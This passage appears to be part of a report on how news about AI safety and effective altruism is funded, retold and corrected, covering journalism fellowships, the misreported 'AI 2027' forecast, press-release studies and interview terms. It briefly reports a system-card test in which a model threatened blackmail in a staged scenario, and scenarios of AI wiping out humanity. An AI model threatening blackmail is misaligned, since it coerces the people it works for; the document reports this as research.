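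Partisan sites have accused Jasmine Sun, a new opinion writer at the New York Times, of not disclosing a financial link to Anthropic. The Times announced her appointment on 17 November. The next day, Anthropic priced its shares for its stock market debut, and the Times published Sun's essay on what the company's employees believe. The financial site ZeroHedge reported that she had earlier received $50,000 through a residency at Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder, which owned Anthropic shares worth more than $55 million when trading opened. The essay didn't mention this. Strom's *NYTimes: Ignore That Anthropic Funding Behind Our New AI Opinion Writer* (2026), on the conservative site Hot Air, repeated the accusation.

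The Chinese news portal Phoenix relayed ZeroHedge's account in *纽约时报AI专栏作者被曝接受Anthropic投资方资助* (2026), but added that there was no direct evidence that an investor had influenced the essay. Omidyar Network replied that its residents have complete editorial autonomy. Crosson said Tarbell had funded Sun's August story about data centres, which disclosed the grant, but not her work at the Times. ZeroHedge's article included no reply from the Times.

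If ZeroHedge described the payment and the shareholding accurately, this complaint is much stronger than the one about Huang, because the funder had a direct financial interest in the company the essay was about, and the essay appeared on the day that company priced its shares. That still wouldn't show that Sun wrote anything she didn't believe.

### What would show a slant

The Washington Examiner reviewed what Tarbell's 2025 fellows had published and found AI safety and regulation among the most frequent topics. Other common subjects were chatbots that encourage self-harm, data security, deepfakes, bias and the energy that data centres use. The Examiner took this as a sign that donors were paying to amplify their own worries. But Allaham and colleagues sorted English-language AI news by the harms it reported and found that most of these topics are also common in the press at large, and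 few of the Examiner's examples concern human extinction.

The review looked only at the fellows, so it can't show that they write differently from anyone else. A proper test would compare their articles with those of staff reporters covering AI at the same outlet in the same months. Coders who don't know who paid for each article could count, for example, how often a story about catastrophe quotes a sceptic and how often a story about a new product mentions a risk. A difference would support the critics' claim that Tarbell picks people who already lean one way, even if it had never influenced anyone.

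That comparison would miss an effect on the newsroom as a whole. An outlet might give its fellow the alarming stories and its staff the cheerful ones, and publish the same mixture as before. To find out, a researcher would have to track an outlet's AI coverage from before the fellow arrived and compare it with coverage at a similar outlet without a fellow. Tarbell has the most useful data because it knows which applicants narrowly missed a place. If those applicants found AI reporting jobs anyway, their articles would be a good guide to what the fellows would have written without the fellowship. The same articles could also be used to settle whether Hobbhahn is right about accuracy.

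Neither the Examiner nor Bass made that comparison. The writer of Amuse on X tried a smaller test, applying for a Tarbell grant as an open AI enthusiast and announcing that a refusal would show that the grants buy a viewpoint. A single refusal would show very little, because any funder turns down proposals for ordinary reasons.

### Other funders, including OpenAI

Not every funder of critical AI reporting worries about extinction. The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that supports journalism, is giving nine reporters up to $25,000 each to investigate how AI affects their communities. Its *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026) accuses the big technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking and pushing inevitability and extinction narratives." Tarbell's opponents, by contrast, associate worries about extinction with people who want to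 hold the industry back. The selection argument applies to both funders, since the Pulitzer Center might not readily choose a reporter who thinks loss of control is the main danger. The center also requires its fellows to write a plan for the impact of their work, much as Tarbell hopes for changes in policy.

AI companies also fund journalism. In July 2023 OpenAI committed $5 million to the American Journalism Project, a nonprofit that makes grants to local newsrooms. The conflict of interest is more direct than in Tarbell's case, because many stories about AI are about OpenAI. According to Amuse on X, Tarbell's rules bar donations from the leading AI labs but not from people who own shares in them.

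A company's grant can influence coverage even if the company doesn't choose the reporter or mention a story. An editor who hopes to renew the money next year may hesitate over another critical article, and nobody outside the newsroom would know. A test similar to the one for Tarbell would compare an outlet's coverage of OpenAI before and after the grant with that of outlets that never took one. Disclosure is harder than for Tarbell, because a grant to the whole newsroom affects everything it publishes about the company, not just one fellow's articles. By the standard that OpenAI held NBC to, an outlet that takes OpenAI's money should disclose the grant in every story about the company.

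## How online commentators repeat and reshape the news

After an outlet publishes a story about AI, people with newsletters, podcasts, video channels and social media accounts retell it to their own audiences. Some know the subject better than the reporter did and improve on the story. Few have an editor, though, and an error they introduce or repeat can stay online for years.

### Why errors last longer online

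Commentators also catch mistakes. In November 2025 Andy Masley, who directs an effective altruist group in Washington, found one in *Empire of AI*, a book by the AI reporter Karen Hao. She had written that a data centre used 1,000 times as much water as a city of 88,000 people. The correct figure was about 0.22 times, according to Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025), so hers was more than 4,000 times too high. Hao promptly corrected it.

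The dispute continued anyway. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued with Masley on X and then blocked him, and people on Bluesky mocked effective altruists for defending data centres. Transformer criticised everyone's behaviour and said it was hard to tell honest correction from belittling women of colour.

Social media posts also become news. Jacob Coxon's warning on leaving Anthropic began as one, and Fortune (2026) called it the first AI warning to go truly mainstream. That is doubtful, given the coverage of Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in 2023, but Coxon did set the news agenda without an editor reading his post first.

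A newspaper normally attaches a correction to the article. A newsletter writer may have nobody to check a post, and has usually emailed it to subscribers by the time someone finds a mistake, so fixing the web version doesn't correct the emailed copies. A podcaster can re-record a passage, but people who have heard the episode won't listen again. On social media, users share screenshots, which the original author can't change.

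### Critics who call AI safety an ideology

"The TESCREAL bundle", a 2024 paper by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, is the best-known statement of this view. The letters stand for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics and drive the race to build AGI. They place people who fear AGI and people rushing to build it in the same tradition, and argue that both draw attention away from the people AI already harms.

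Nirit Weiss-Blatt, Gebru, and Torres are all right that reporters often leave out the ideas behind a forecast of extinction. But Gebru and Torres's label, "TESCREAL", is a poor fit for someone like Hinton, who came to fear AI after a long career building it. A reporter who uses it to mean "worried about AI" will attribute beliefs to some people that they have never held.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who works at the institute Gebru founded, focus on hype. On their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, they read out claims about AI and criticize them. Hao was the guest on the 2024 episode *How LLMs Are Breaking the News*, where she said that too many reporters think they are covering a technology. She thinks AI is like any other beat, and that reporters should cover the people and money behind it.

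The episode includes a good example of how to cover a dispute over research. When Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 after a row over a paper she had written with Bender and others, several outlets broke the news and referred to the paper. Hao got a copy from Bender and published a summary in about a day. She had half expected something damning, but found a synthesis of evidence that researchers already knew. Reporters could also read and summarize an alarming AI safety paper when they cover it.

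Bender and Hanna also discussed an Adweek report that Google was paying small publishers a five-figure sum a year to publish three articles a day with an AI tool. The tool summarised material from other websites without their owners' permission and colour-coded the text by how closely it matched the source. Bender pointed out that the most accurate passages were therefore the closest to plagiarism. Google denied that publishers were using the tool to republish other outlets' work. If Adweek was right, a publisher could retell a story under the name of someone who had never read the original.

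The show exists to deflate claims about AI, so a listener will learn less from it about which ones hold up.

### Critics who call it alarmism

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the fear of AI a moral panic in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He compared those who support the panic to the supporters of Prohibition, when Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol and bootleggers made money from the ban. The bootleggers in his comparison are executives who want regulation that would shut out their competitors. He also thinks it is a basic mistake to imagine that software could decide to kill anyone.

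David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, took a similar view of the "doomer" story in August 2025. *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) explains why he thinks humans are still in control.

Andreessen is right that reporters should ask who gains from a warning, as Weiss-Blatt urges too. They should also ask what he gains, because his firm invests in AI companies. The answer matters less than he suggests in either case, because people can profit from true claims, as bootleggers did when warnings about alcohol led to Prohibition.

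Other sceptics suspect that the alarm is advertising. Observational Epidemiology's *Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), a blog post about an Anthropic model that finds security flaws, accuses journalists of believing whatever the company told them. It quotes the writer Cal Newport on an experiment by the security expert Stanislav Fort, in which eight existing models all found a flaw that Anthropic had used to show off its model. Reporters should ask for this kind of check, but the blog's readers get it third-hand, and the summary doesn't specify whether the eight models searched the whole operating system or looked only at the faulty code, a much easier task.

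The same post advises readers to treat any story about AI showing initiative or blackmailing people like a report of paranormal activity. Anyone who followed that advice would have dismissed reports of a real attack on Hugging Face in July.

### Writers who share the concerns

Zvi Mowshowitz writes long weekly round-ups of AI news and quotes his sources at length, so readers can often check his interpretation against the original. Transformer is shorter and more like a conventional news outlet, and it also mocks its own side. Its list of the year's worst takes included its editor's complaint, made a day before the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws, that AI safety groups had lost every major policy fight.

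The communications team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published AI StopWatch since May 2026. MIRI wants to stop the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. AI StopWatch posts two to five items a day for people outside the field. Mitch Howe, a former teacher who works on it, wrote that reading about AI is like reading pages from many different books with the same title. On the same day, sometimes in the same publication, one article will claim that AI will take every job and another that it is a useless scam.

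That complaint about the press is fair, and the problem is harder to fix than a factual error because each article may be accurate. Howe's solution is to use one consistent frame, which StopWatch states in its tagline, "Dispatches from a world racing to extinction". He says the team tries to call out bad arguments on its own side. Still, people who have already made up their minds on the main question will tend to choose stories that fit their answer, just as a donor can tilt coverage by choosing the reporter.

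### How a forecast became a doomsday that slipped

In April 2025 a small research group, the AI Futures Project, published "AI 2027", a detailed story of how AI could automate its own development and become superintelligent. Its writers included former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster Eli Lifland, and Scott Alexander, who writes the popular newsletter Astral Codex Ten. In one of the story's two endings, AI wipes out humanity in 2030, and in the other, governments step in and people survive. Alexander acknowledged in his newsletter post *Introducing AI 2027* that things might go slower or faster.

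The title *AI 2027* came from the year the AI Futures Project thought AGI was most likely to arrive, which is the mode of its forecast. The median is the date by which a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived. Someone could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still have a later median, because AGI could be decades away but can't arrive before today. The table gives the medians from the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

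| Forecaster | Median for AGI, April 2025 | Median for AGI, January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2½ years |
| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3½ years |

In November 2025 Kokotajlo posted that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. He wrote that the group's forecasts had been later than 2027 from the start, and that he now told people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

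The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI hype, presented the post as an announcement in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He described a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027 and "in short order kills us all", leaving out the ending in which people survive. He also wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. That is just about right, since Kokotajlo's median was around 2030, but few readers would guess that he thought the odds were close to even.

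Marcus makes a better complaint about podcasts, saying that several popular shows promoted "AI 2027" and refused to let him reply. Alexander and Kokotajlo did go on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast to promote it. A news reporter covering the same document would normally have called a critic, but podcasters are free to invite anyone they like.

Marketing AI Institute's *Moving Back the Timeline for AGI* then told business readers that the "new consensus" was 2030. It did mention Kokotajlo's uncertainty, but even the group had no consensus, as Lifland's median in November was 2035. Transformer, which is sympathetic to AI safety, put *AI 2027* on its list of worst takes and made fun of the moving date. The joke is fair, because naming a report after a year invites people to take the year as its prediction. Kokotajlo's own median had been 2027 while he worked on the early drafts.

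The news stories in January 2026 made bigger mistakes. After the group published a new forecasting model at the end of December, the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Independent and the Daily Mirror ran similar stories. Sheridan (2026) wrote in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, on the business site Inc., that Kokotajlo and his colleagues had announced that AI would become superintelligent by April 2027 and destroy humanity as a result. She wrote that he now forecast superintelligence for 2034.

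The 2034 figure seems to come from the new model's website, which by default showed results from Lifland's settings, not Kokotajlo's. Comparing it with 2027 suggests a seven-year delay, two or three times the shift in either man's median forecast for AGI. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called Kokotajlo a "doomsayer" who was "backpedaling" and repeated the 2034 date. But it also described the happier ending and noted that he had never called the scenario a prophecy.

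The AI Futures Project accepted some of the blame, admitting that it had not displayed its old medians prominently. It changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword of "AI 2027". It also wrote to the outlets, but the only one that answered denied that its article was wrong.

By 19 January somebody had copied Sheridan's full article to a personal blog, and a correction at Inc. would not have reached that copy. The idea of a failed prediction also lasted. In *Automating Humanity's Doom*, a newsletter post written after the group published a more hopeful scenario in July 2026, Foster still says the original "predicted" a 2027 race ending in either human extinction or an extreme concentration of power. Foster kept both endings, which Marcus and Sheridan had not, but left out the uncertainty. The group had also revised its forecasts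 again in April, so even an accurate article from January is now out of date.

### Do critical posts travel further?

Newton Palmer of CEA says that critical posts about effective altruism outperform favourable ones and that the same few frames recur. She wrote that on a bad day a single critical thread has outperformed everything positive published that day. CEA regularly corrects factual errors, but this rarely changes the frames, because the criticism often isn't about the event that prompted it.

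Her figures suggest another explanation for the difference in reach. CEA gained only 299 followers on X in a year, and about 12,000 across its six channels. It had nobody working only on social media until four weeks before she gave those numbers. She also thinks that institutions' accounts carry much less weight than personal ones. If the favourable posts come mainly from small institutional accounts and the critical ones from individuals with large followings, criticism will reach more people even if readers don't prefer it.

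Research on other subjects suggests that they do have such a taste. Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023) analysed experiments in which the website Upworthy showed different readers different headlines for the same story, and found that each extra negative word raised the rate of clicks by about 2.3%. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2021) studied posts by American politicians and news organisations, and found that each word referring to the opposing political side raised the odds of a share by 67%. Neither study looked at effective altruism, and the Upworthy study measured clicks, not shares.

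Material from within the movement can also spread widely. In July 2025 the careers group 80,000 Hours published a YouTube video dramatising "AI 2027". The video drew millions of views, but it was about the danger of AI, and alarming news may spread as well as hostile news.

A proper test would collect every public post that mentions effective altruism over several months. Coders who can't see the view counts would mark each post as favourable, critical or neutral, and researchers would compare the post's views with what the same account usually gets. If critical posts still did better, Newton Palmer would be right that the content makes the difference. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Coding how each post frames the subject would also show whether the same frames return after unrelated events.

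Howe's data for AI StopWatch are the closest thing to a test of her claim about frames, though they cover AI in general. Since January 2026 he and his colleagues have collected about 3,400 articles, opinion pieces and videos. Claude, Anthropic's model, lists up to four unstated assumptions in each and sorts them into groups once a week. In April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home, and the suspect was reportedly worried about human extinction. Items sharing that worry became slightly more common, but they were soon far outnumbered by items calling talk of extinction either fearmongering or a way to hype company valuations. Both accusations are years old, which fits Newton Palmer's account. But when reports appeared in February that the American military had used Claude in its assault on Iran, the idea that AI is the key to winning wars became much more common.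 This suggests that the event affects which frames appear.

Howe calls his method crude. He also uses an Anthropic model to label coverage that is partly about Anthropic, and he describes no check of its labels against human readers. His charts count what people published, not how many saw it, so they can't show which frames reach the largest audience.

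## What researchers do before a story is published

Researchers have little control over how commentators retell a story, but they can influence the first version. They often write the summary that a reporter reads, and they can agree terms for an interview, ask to check their quotations, or refuse to talk. There is good evidence on how much the summary matters, but people in effective altruism and AI safety have argued for years, mostly from anecdotes, about whether to talk to reporters at all.

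### Where exaggeration starts

A press release is a short account of a finding that an institution sends to reporters. Scientists who dislike the resulting news tend to blame the reporters, so Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues at Cardiff University checked where exaggeration in health news began. For *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), they collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, and compared each with the original paper and any news coverage, 668 stories in all.

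They looked for advice to readers, causal claims based only on correlations, and conclusions about humans drawn from work on animals, cells or simulations. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the paper.

| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that contained it | News stories that contained it when the release did | News stories that contained it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
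| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Humans inferred from animals, cells or simulations | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Scientists normally approve a release before it goes out, so Sumner and colleagues hold them responsible for most of the exaggeration.

The team repeated the study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015 (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019, *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*). They found almost the same pattern for causal claims (82% against 16%) and for claims about humans (72% against 9%), but not for advice. They suspect this was because of their coding, which would have counted a sensible warning not to eat too much chocolate as an exaggeration if the paper didn't include it.

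Exaggerated press releases may well get slightly more coverage, but the evidence is not clear. In each category of the 2011 sample, exaggerated releases led to at least one news story about seven percentage points more often, a gap that chance could easily produce. The gaps in the repeat study also favoured exaggerated releases, and Bratton and colleagues mention a Dutch study in which such releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

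None of this proves that reporters copied the releases, since press officers and reporters may be tempted to overstate the same findings.

### A trial of more careful releases

The Cardiff team ran an experiment to test cause and effect, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019). They persuaded nine British press offices to send them drafts just before release, and randomly assigned 312 releases to four groups. For the first group, they suggested a headline and main claim that matched the strength of the evidence, such as "may increase" for a correlation and "increases" for an experiment. For the second, they suggested an explicit statement of whether the study could show cause. The third group received both suggestions, and the control group received a harmless synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could refuse the suggestions.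 Researchers who didn't know which suggestions each release had received then coded 2,257 news stories.

They analysed the results in two ways. The intention-to-treat analysis compares the groups as randomised, whether or not the offices took the advice. The as-treated analysis compares releases by the wording reporters saw, regardless of group.

| What the news story contained | Intention to treat: suggestion made / not made | As treated: release had the wording / lacked it |
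|---|---|---|
| Headline that matched the evidence | 56% / 52% | 60% / 32% |
| Main claim that matched the evidence | 62% / 60% | 67% / 39% |
| Statement about whether the study shows cause | 15% / 10% | 20% / under 1% |

In the randomised comparison, only the four-point difference in headlines was statistically significant, and it came from the releases that received both suggestions. Headlines in that group matched the evidence in 62% of stories. Where the team suggested only new wording, the figure was 49%, slightly lower than in the control group. This is weak support for the idea that rewording a release improves the news.

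The trial had little chance of finding more, because the releases in different groups ended up much alike. The main claim matched the evidence in 91% of the releases where the team had offered to align it and in 82% of the others. Many press offices were already writing carefully, and they accepted only 41% of the suggested headlines and 60% of the suggested main claims. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports that causal overstatements became less common after the 2014 study, so the offices may have improved their releases before the trial began.

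The as-treated differences are much larger, but they lose the protection of randomisation, and might arise because careful press offices deal with careful reporters. That explanation doesn't fit the last row of the table very well. Reporters almost never wrote an explicit statement about cause unless the release had one, and it is hard to see where the 20% came from if not from the release. Reporters probably do follow the wording of a release, but this trial can't show how strongly.

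In the trial's randomised comparison, 55% of releases made the news whether or not the team had offered to align their claims. In the as-treated analysis, 66% of releases with an explicit statement about cause made the news, compared with 52% of those without one. Press officers therefore have little evidence that including a caveat will lose them the story.

### AI preprints and system cards

These studies cover only health research, and AI safety findings reach reporters differently. Many appear as preprints, which researchers post online before any peer review. The Cardiff team judged press releases by how far they departed from the peer-reviewed paper. A release that matches a preprint can still exaggerate, because the preprint itself may exaggerate. A company's system card is an even weaker standard, since the company that wrote it also sells the model.

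Often a researcher's blog post or thread on X takes the place of a press release. A hurried reporter has as much reason to borrow wording from a thread as from a release, so the main lesson probably still applies. The caveats are different, though. A health reporter needs to know whether a study was an experiment, while a reporter on AI safety needs to know what the researchers told the model to do, whether they staged the situation, and how many people answered a survey question.

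Where the caveat goes probably matters too. In the as-treated analysis, a fifth of stories repeated a release's explicit statement about cause, while two thirds matched its main claim when that claim was well worded (though 39% of stories had a well-worded claim even when the release did not). Anthropic's system card explained the limits of its blackmail test, but TechCrunch's headline left them out. A sentence such as "in a fictional scenario that left it two options, the model threatened blackmail in 84% of runs" is harder to quote misleadingly than an 84% figure with the explanation nearby. The researchers should put the same condition in the title of their post, because news headlines in the trial tended to match the headlines of the releases.

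### Embargoes and briefings

A research group can also give reporters time to read by sending material early under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. The reporter must agree before the group sends anything, and may need an editor's permission to do so. A briefing before the embargo ends lets several reporters question the researchers at once.

Instead of sharing the story with many outlets under embargo, a research group can offer it to one as an exclusive, typically with a head start of 30 minutes to two hours. Outlets like exclusives because readers click on the first article they find. But other newsrooms then have to rush to catch up, so an embargo is better for a complicated finding.

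### On the record, on background, off the record

An interview is on the record unless both sides agree otherwise. A journalist who has covered AI for over a year sets out the usual terms in *How to Talk to Journalists*.

| Term | What the journalist may publish | Whom the story names |
|---|---|---|
| On the record | Anything said | The speaker |
| On background | What was said, as a quotation or a paraphrase by agreement | Nobody, but it gives an agreed description, such as "a researcher at the company" |
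| Deep background | The information | Nobody, and it doesn't identify the organisation |
| Off the record | Nothing directly from the conversation | Nobody |

People often misunderstand these terms, and their meanings vary between journalists and countries. The journalist therefore advises sources to drop the jargon and ask two questions: "Who will you attribute this to?" and "Will you quote me or paraphrase?" Sources need the answers before they say anything sensitive, because declaring a remark off the record afterwards doesn't bind anyone.

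Off the record also protects a source less than it seems to, because the journalist can confirm the tip with somebody else and publish it with that person as the source. All these terms govern only what appears in print, so a source who wants the conversation itself kept secret has to ask for that separately, and only professional reputation enforces any of these agreements.

A researcher explaining a published paper has little reason to be anonymous and should normally speak on the record. Speaking on background, where the reporter describes the source without naming them, suits an employee of an AI company who wants to discuss a problem there. The description still needs care, because "a researcher who was in the room" may identify one person.

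The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is more cautious. It tells members of the movement to assume that a reporter may use anything they say before, during or after an interview, and warns that switching between terms in one conversation causes confusion. The journalist is happy for a source to switch as often as they like, provided the two agree each time, but a beginner would do better with CEA's rule.

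### Checking quotations

Some sources ask for quote approval, the right to see their quotations before publication and reject them. Some publications reasonably forbid this, because a politician could use it to remove an accurate but embarrassing remark. Asking a reporter to confirm a number or read back a technical paragraph is a much smaller request.

Sebastian Schwiecker, who founded the German donation platform Effektiv Spenden, asks to see drafts so that he can check the facts, but doesn't insist. A commenter with 25 years of interviews, replying to Julia Wise's *Media attention on EA (again)* (2022), tells people to agree on terms, request quote approval and make their own recording, and otherwise to refuse the interview. A recording helps if there is a dispute, though some places require everyone's consent to record.

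Others prefer to answer in writing, which guards against careless remarks. A journalist who commented on Wise's *EA will likely get more attention soon* (2022) disliked this because emailed answers make flat quotations and reporters find it harder to ignore guidance from somebody they have met. A researcher can do both by talking on the phone and then emailing the two or three sentences that must be exactly right.

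### Reporters, rehearsals and other experts

A researcher with a finding to announce can choose which reporter to tell. A reporter's earlier articles show whether they know the subject and whether they break news or only comment on it. Experienced beat reporters are usually the safer choice, though they ask harder questions. When a reporter makes the first contact, the researcher doesn't have this choice but can ask about the story's angle, who else the reporter is interviewing, and when the story will run.

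Media training is mostly rehearsal. CEA advises people to choose one to three points and practise explaining them, since even "What is effective altruism?" is hard to answer briefly. Commenting on that advice, Jonas Vollmer warned against repeating an accusation in order to deny it. A reporter may print a line like "People sometimes think EA is a cult, but it's not", and Vollmer had seen one in the subheading of an otherwise favourable article. He also cited research suggesting that debunking a myth can strengthen belief in it. Later studies have mostly failed to find that effect, but his warning about being quoted doesn't depend on it.

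Media training can go too far. Politicians learn to acknowledge a question and then return to their message, which the AI journalist considers too uncooperative for an ordinary interview. A researcher who does this will sound as if they are hiding something.

The interviewee can also suggest other people to talk to. CEA tells its members to refer questions outside their expertise to someone else, and the journalist who commented on Wise's post asked sources to be "a guide not a gatekeeper". Effective altruists publish so much online that a reporter on a deadline can't read it all, and a bad reporter can pick out whatever suits the story. The Science Media Centre in London offers a similar service for all the sciences. It holds briefings and sends reporters comments from experts, though some science journalists complain that this makes newsrooms lazy. A list of suggested sources that includes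 a well-informed critic and discloses any shared funder would partly answer that complaint.

### The case for refusing

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks that "don't talk to journalists" is a healthy norm, like not smoking. In a 2022 forum discussion, he wrote that almost everyone he knew who had given an interview about something connected with the community had regretted it. He said that journalists had twisted their words and that the interviewees had no way to object.

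When another user thought this exaggerated, Habryka accepted that he had probably heard more about the bad cases. People may also misjudge how they come across. A user called Elizabeth said that she and others in Seattle had talked to a reporter for an article on young philanthropists. The published article criticised them for caring about poverty abroad instead of the opera, and she thought she sounded like an idiot. Two other users who had read it thought it portrayed effective altruism fairly well.

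People in these circles most often cite the case of Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten. He wrote his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, which was popular in Silicon Valley, under his first and middle names. He deleted it in June 2020. He said that Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter, had described a mostly positive article but planned to print his full name, which Alexander feared would affect his patients and his safety. By his account, Metz told him that Times policy required real names. Alexander relaunched his blog in January 2021 and revealed his surname, Siskind, himself.

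Metz's article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", appeared that February. It presented the blog as a way to understand how people whose companies affect millions think, and as a place where they discussed ideas that others consider dangerous. That is a legitimate subject, and a journalist doesn't need an influential writer's approval to profile him. Metz later defended the article in an interview with the blogger Zack Davis.

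Alexander replied that it misled readers through association. His main example was the claim that he had "aligned himself with Charles Murray", in a sentence that identified Murray as a writer who had proposed a link between race and IQ. In the post in question, Alexander had named Murray as the one public figure who agreed with him about why people are poor and what to do about it.

The name was correct, so the dispute over it is about policy. Alexander has a stronger case on the sentence about Murray, which was literally true but comes close to misreporting. Many readers would conclude that he had endorsed Murray's views on race in that post, and anyone can check that the post was about poverty. His own views on race and IQ are a separate question, which can't be settled from that post.

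But the case is a poor argument for refusing interviews, because Alexander's blog was public and Metz could have written about him without his help.

### The case for talking

If the people who know a subject won't talk, a reporter will quote somebody else. In 2022 a forum user pointed out that the top three German Google results for "longtermism" were all very negative, two of them from major news magazines. AI companies have press officers ready to talk to reporters, so a safety researcher who stays silent leaves them to explain the risks of their own products. Media coverage can also give researchers influence. The University of Waterloo's *Engaging with the Media* quotes Blair Feltmate, a professor of climate adaptation, as saying that government ministers come to academics who often appear in the media.

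Schwiecker's experience is the opposite of Habryka's. He had spoken to 20 to 30 journalists in three years, never turned one down, and thought every resulting piece did more good than harm. He admits his situation was special, because he mostly talked about giving to present-day causes, and did so in Germany and Switzerland, where few people had heard of effective altruism.

The difference may be that Schwiecker was explaining his own work, while Habryka's friends were answering questions about a community and the people in it. A researcher with a paper to discuss is closer to Schwiecker's position and should probably take a reporter's call.

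Another forum user, Devin Kalish, had noticed that the most accurate articles about effective altruism tended to include interviews with effective altruists. This doesn't show that the interviews helped, because a writer planning a hostile piece may not ask for one. John Maxwell suggested, half joking, that people toss a coin to decide whether to accept each interview request and then compare the articles, which would be a better test than either side has offered.

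### CEA's change of policy

Kerry Vaughan's *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (2017) explains why CEA avoided the mass media for years. Vaughan argued that ideas keep more of their nuance when people can cover more of them, in more depth, with more feedback and in a more open-minded atmosphere. A long conversation does well on all four counts, and a political argument on Twitter does badly. His example of the harm was earning to give, which philosophers had discussed in long, careful papers but which reached the public as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." He also worried that a distorted first impression could put people off permanently.

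In May 2022, as money and attention grew, Wise announced a more active approach to the press. She wrote that most of the movement's organisations had done little or nothing to seek coverage and had missed chances to explain their work. Staff at several of them were now working with a communications firm, and she asked projects for success stories to offer to journalists. She still advised against answering critics point by point. In November, after FTX collapsed, she repeated the earlier cautious advice for individuals. By then CEA had hired Shakeel Hashim, who now edits Transformer, to handle communications for the whole movement.

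The main criticism came the following month, when Arepo (2022), in *Revisiting EA's media policy*, complained that CEA had relied on an untested theory for five years. He argued that if supporters stay silent, detractors will supply most of the coverage. He also thought the publicity had centred on William MacAskill and his fellow founder Toby Ord, so damage to either man's reputation would hurt everybody.

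Arepo later qualified one of his examples. In 2018 a reporter from The Economist wanted to visit a hotel in Blackpool where effective altruists lived cheaply while they worked on their projects. The residents turned him away, and his article ended with a neighbouring hotelier swearing about the noise. Arepo blamed CEA's influence. Holly Morgan, who was running retreats there, replied that she had told the reporter not to come because she was exhausted, the hotel was full, and she feared that publicity would attract freeloaders, but that he came anyway. Arepo then amended his post to say that the advice had come mostly from her own experience.

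Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, defended having little media coverage, but said CEA had already become much keener on it from 2020. In most surveys he had seen, only about 5% of the movement's members had joined through the media, although most people who had heard of the movement had heard of it that way. Media coverage might therefore create few members and most of the opponents. Arepo answered that people are bad at recalling what first influenced them. This is true, and it weakens any survey of this kind.

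The two also drew opposite lessons from FTX. Todd thought MacAskill's book campaign made the coverage worse because effective altruism was still fresh in reporters' minds when the scandal broke. Arepo thought years of steady articles on many subjects would have made the link between MacAskill and FTX less striking. Todd may be right that the campaign led to more stories, but Bankman-Fried's own ties to the movement would have led reporters to it anyway.

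## Asking for a correction after publication

Some errors reach print even when a researcher prepares carefully. The researcher can ask the outlet for a correction, and most outlets have a procedure for handling these requests. A study of ten American newspapers in the early 2000s found that they almost never acted on them. Several recent complaints about stories on AI and effective altruism were more successful.

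### Whom to write to

Before contacting anyone, the researcher should save a copy of the page, because outlets sometimes edit a story without telling readers.

The reporter is normally the right person to contact first, because reporters know their stories and can often get a small error fixed the same day. But the reporter may not have written the headline, and has a personal reason to avoid an official correction. Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl (2012), in *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, since a journalist who admits every mistake can look worse than careless colleagues who stay quiet.

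If the reporter refuses or doesn't answer, the researcher can write to the corrections desk, whose address is often on the outlet's website. The message should contain the whole complaint, so that nobody has to piece it together from forwarded emails. After that, the researcher can try the editor responsible for the story, or the ombudsman, whom some outlets call a public editor or readers' editor. NPR, for example, added a correction note to its story about Rich Lowry after its public editor had criticised it. But many outlets have no ombudsman, and the New York Times abolished the post in 2017.

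Some countries also have a press regulator or council. In Britain, the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) covers most national newspapers. It accepts complaints about accuracy within four months of publication, or within a year if the article is still online, and gives the newspaper 28 days to settle the matter with the complainant. If it upholds a complaint, it can make the newspaper publish a correction or the ruling.

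Getting a correction after publication is slow. In February 2017 the Mail on Sunday reported that manipulated data on global warming had duped world leaders. Bob Ward of the London School of Economics complained, and IPSO ruled against the newspaper that September. By then few people would have remembered the story, but the ruling gave climate scientists something authoritative to cite.

IPSO has no power over any of the outlets in the cases below. The Guardian never joined and has its own readers' editor. The BBC runs its own complaints process, and complainants can appeal to Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator. The other three outlets are American, and the United States has had no national press council since 1984.

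A researcher can publish a rebuttal at any time without permission. It usually makes sense to ask the editor privately for a correction first, because the editor can then fix the mistake without public embarrassment, which would make the rebuttal unnecessary. If other outlets have republished the story, the researcher has to ask each of them separately.

### What a good request contains

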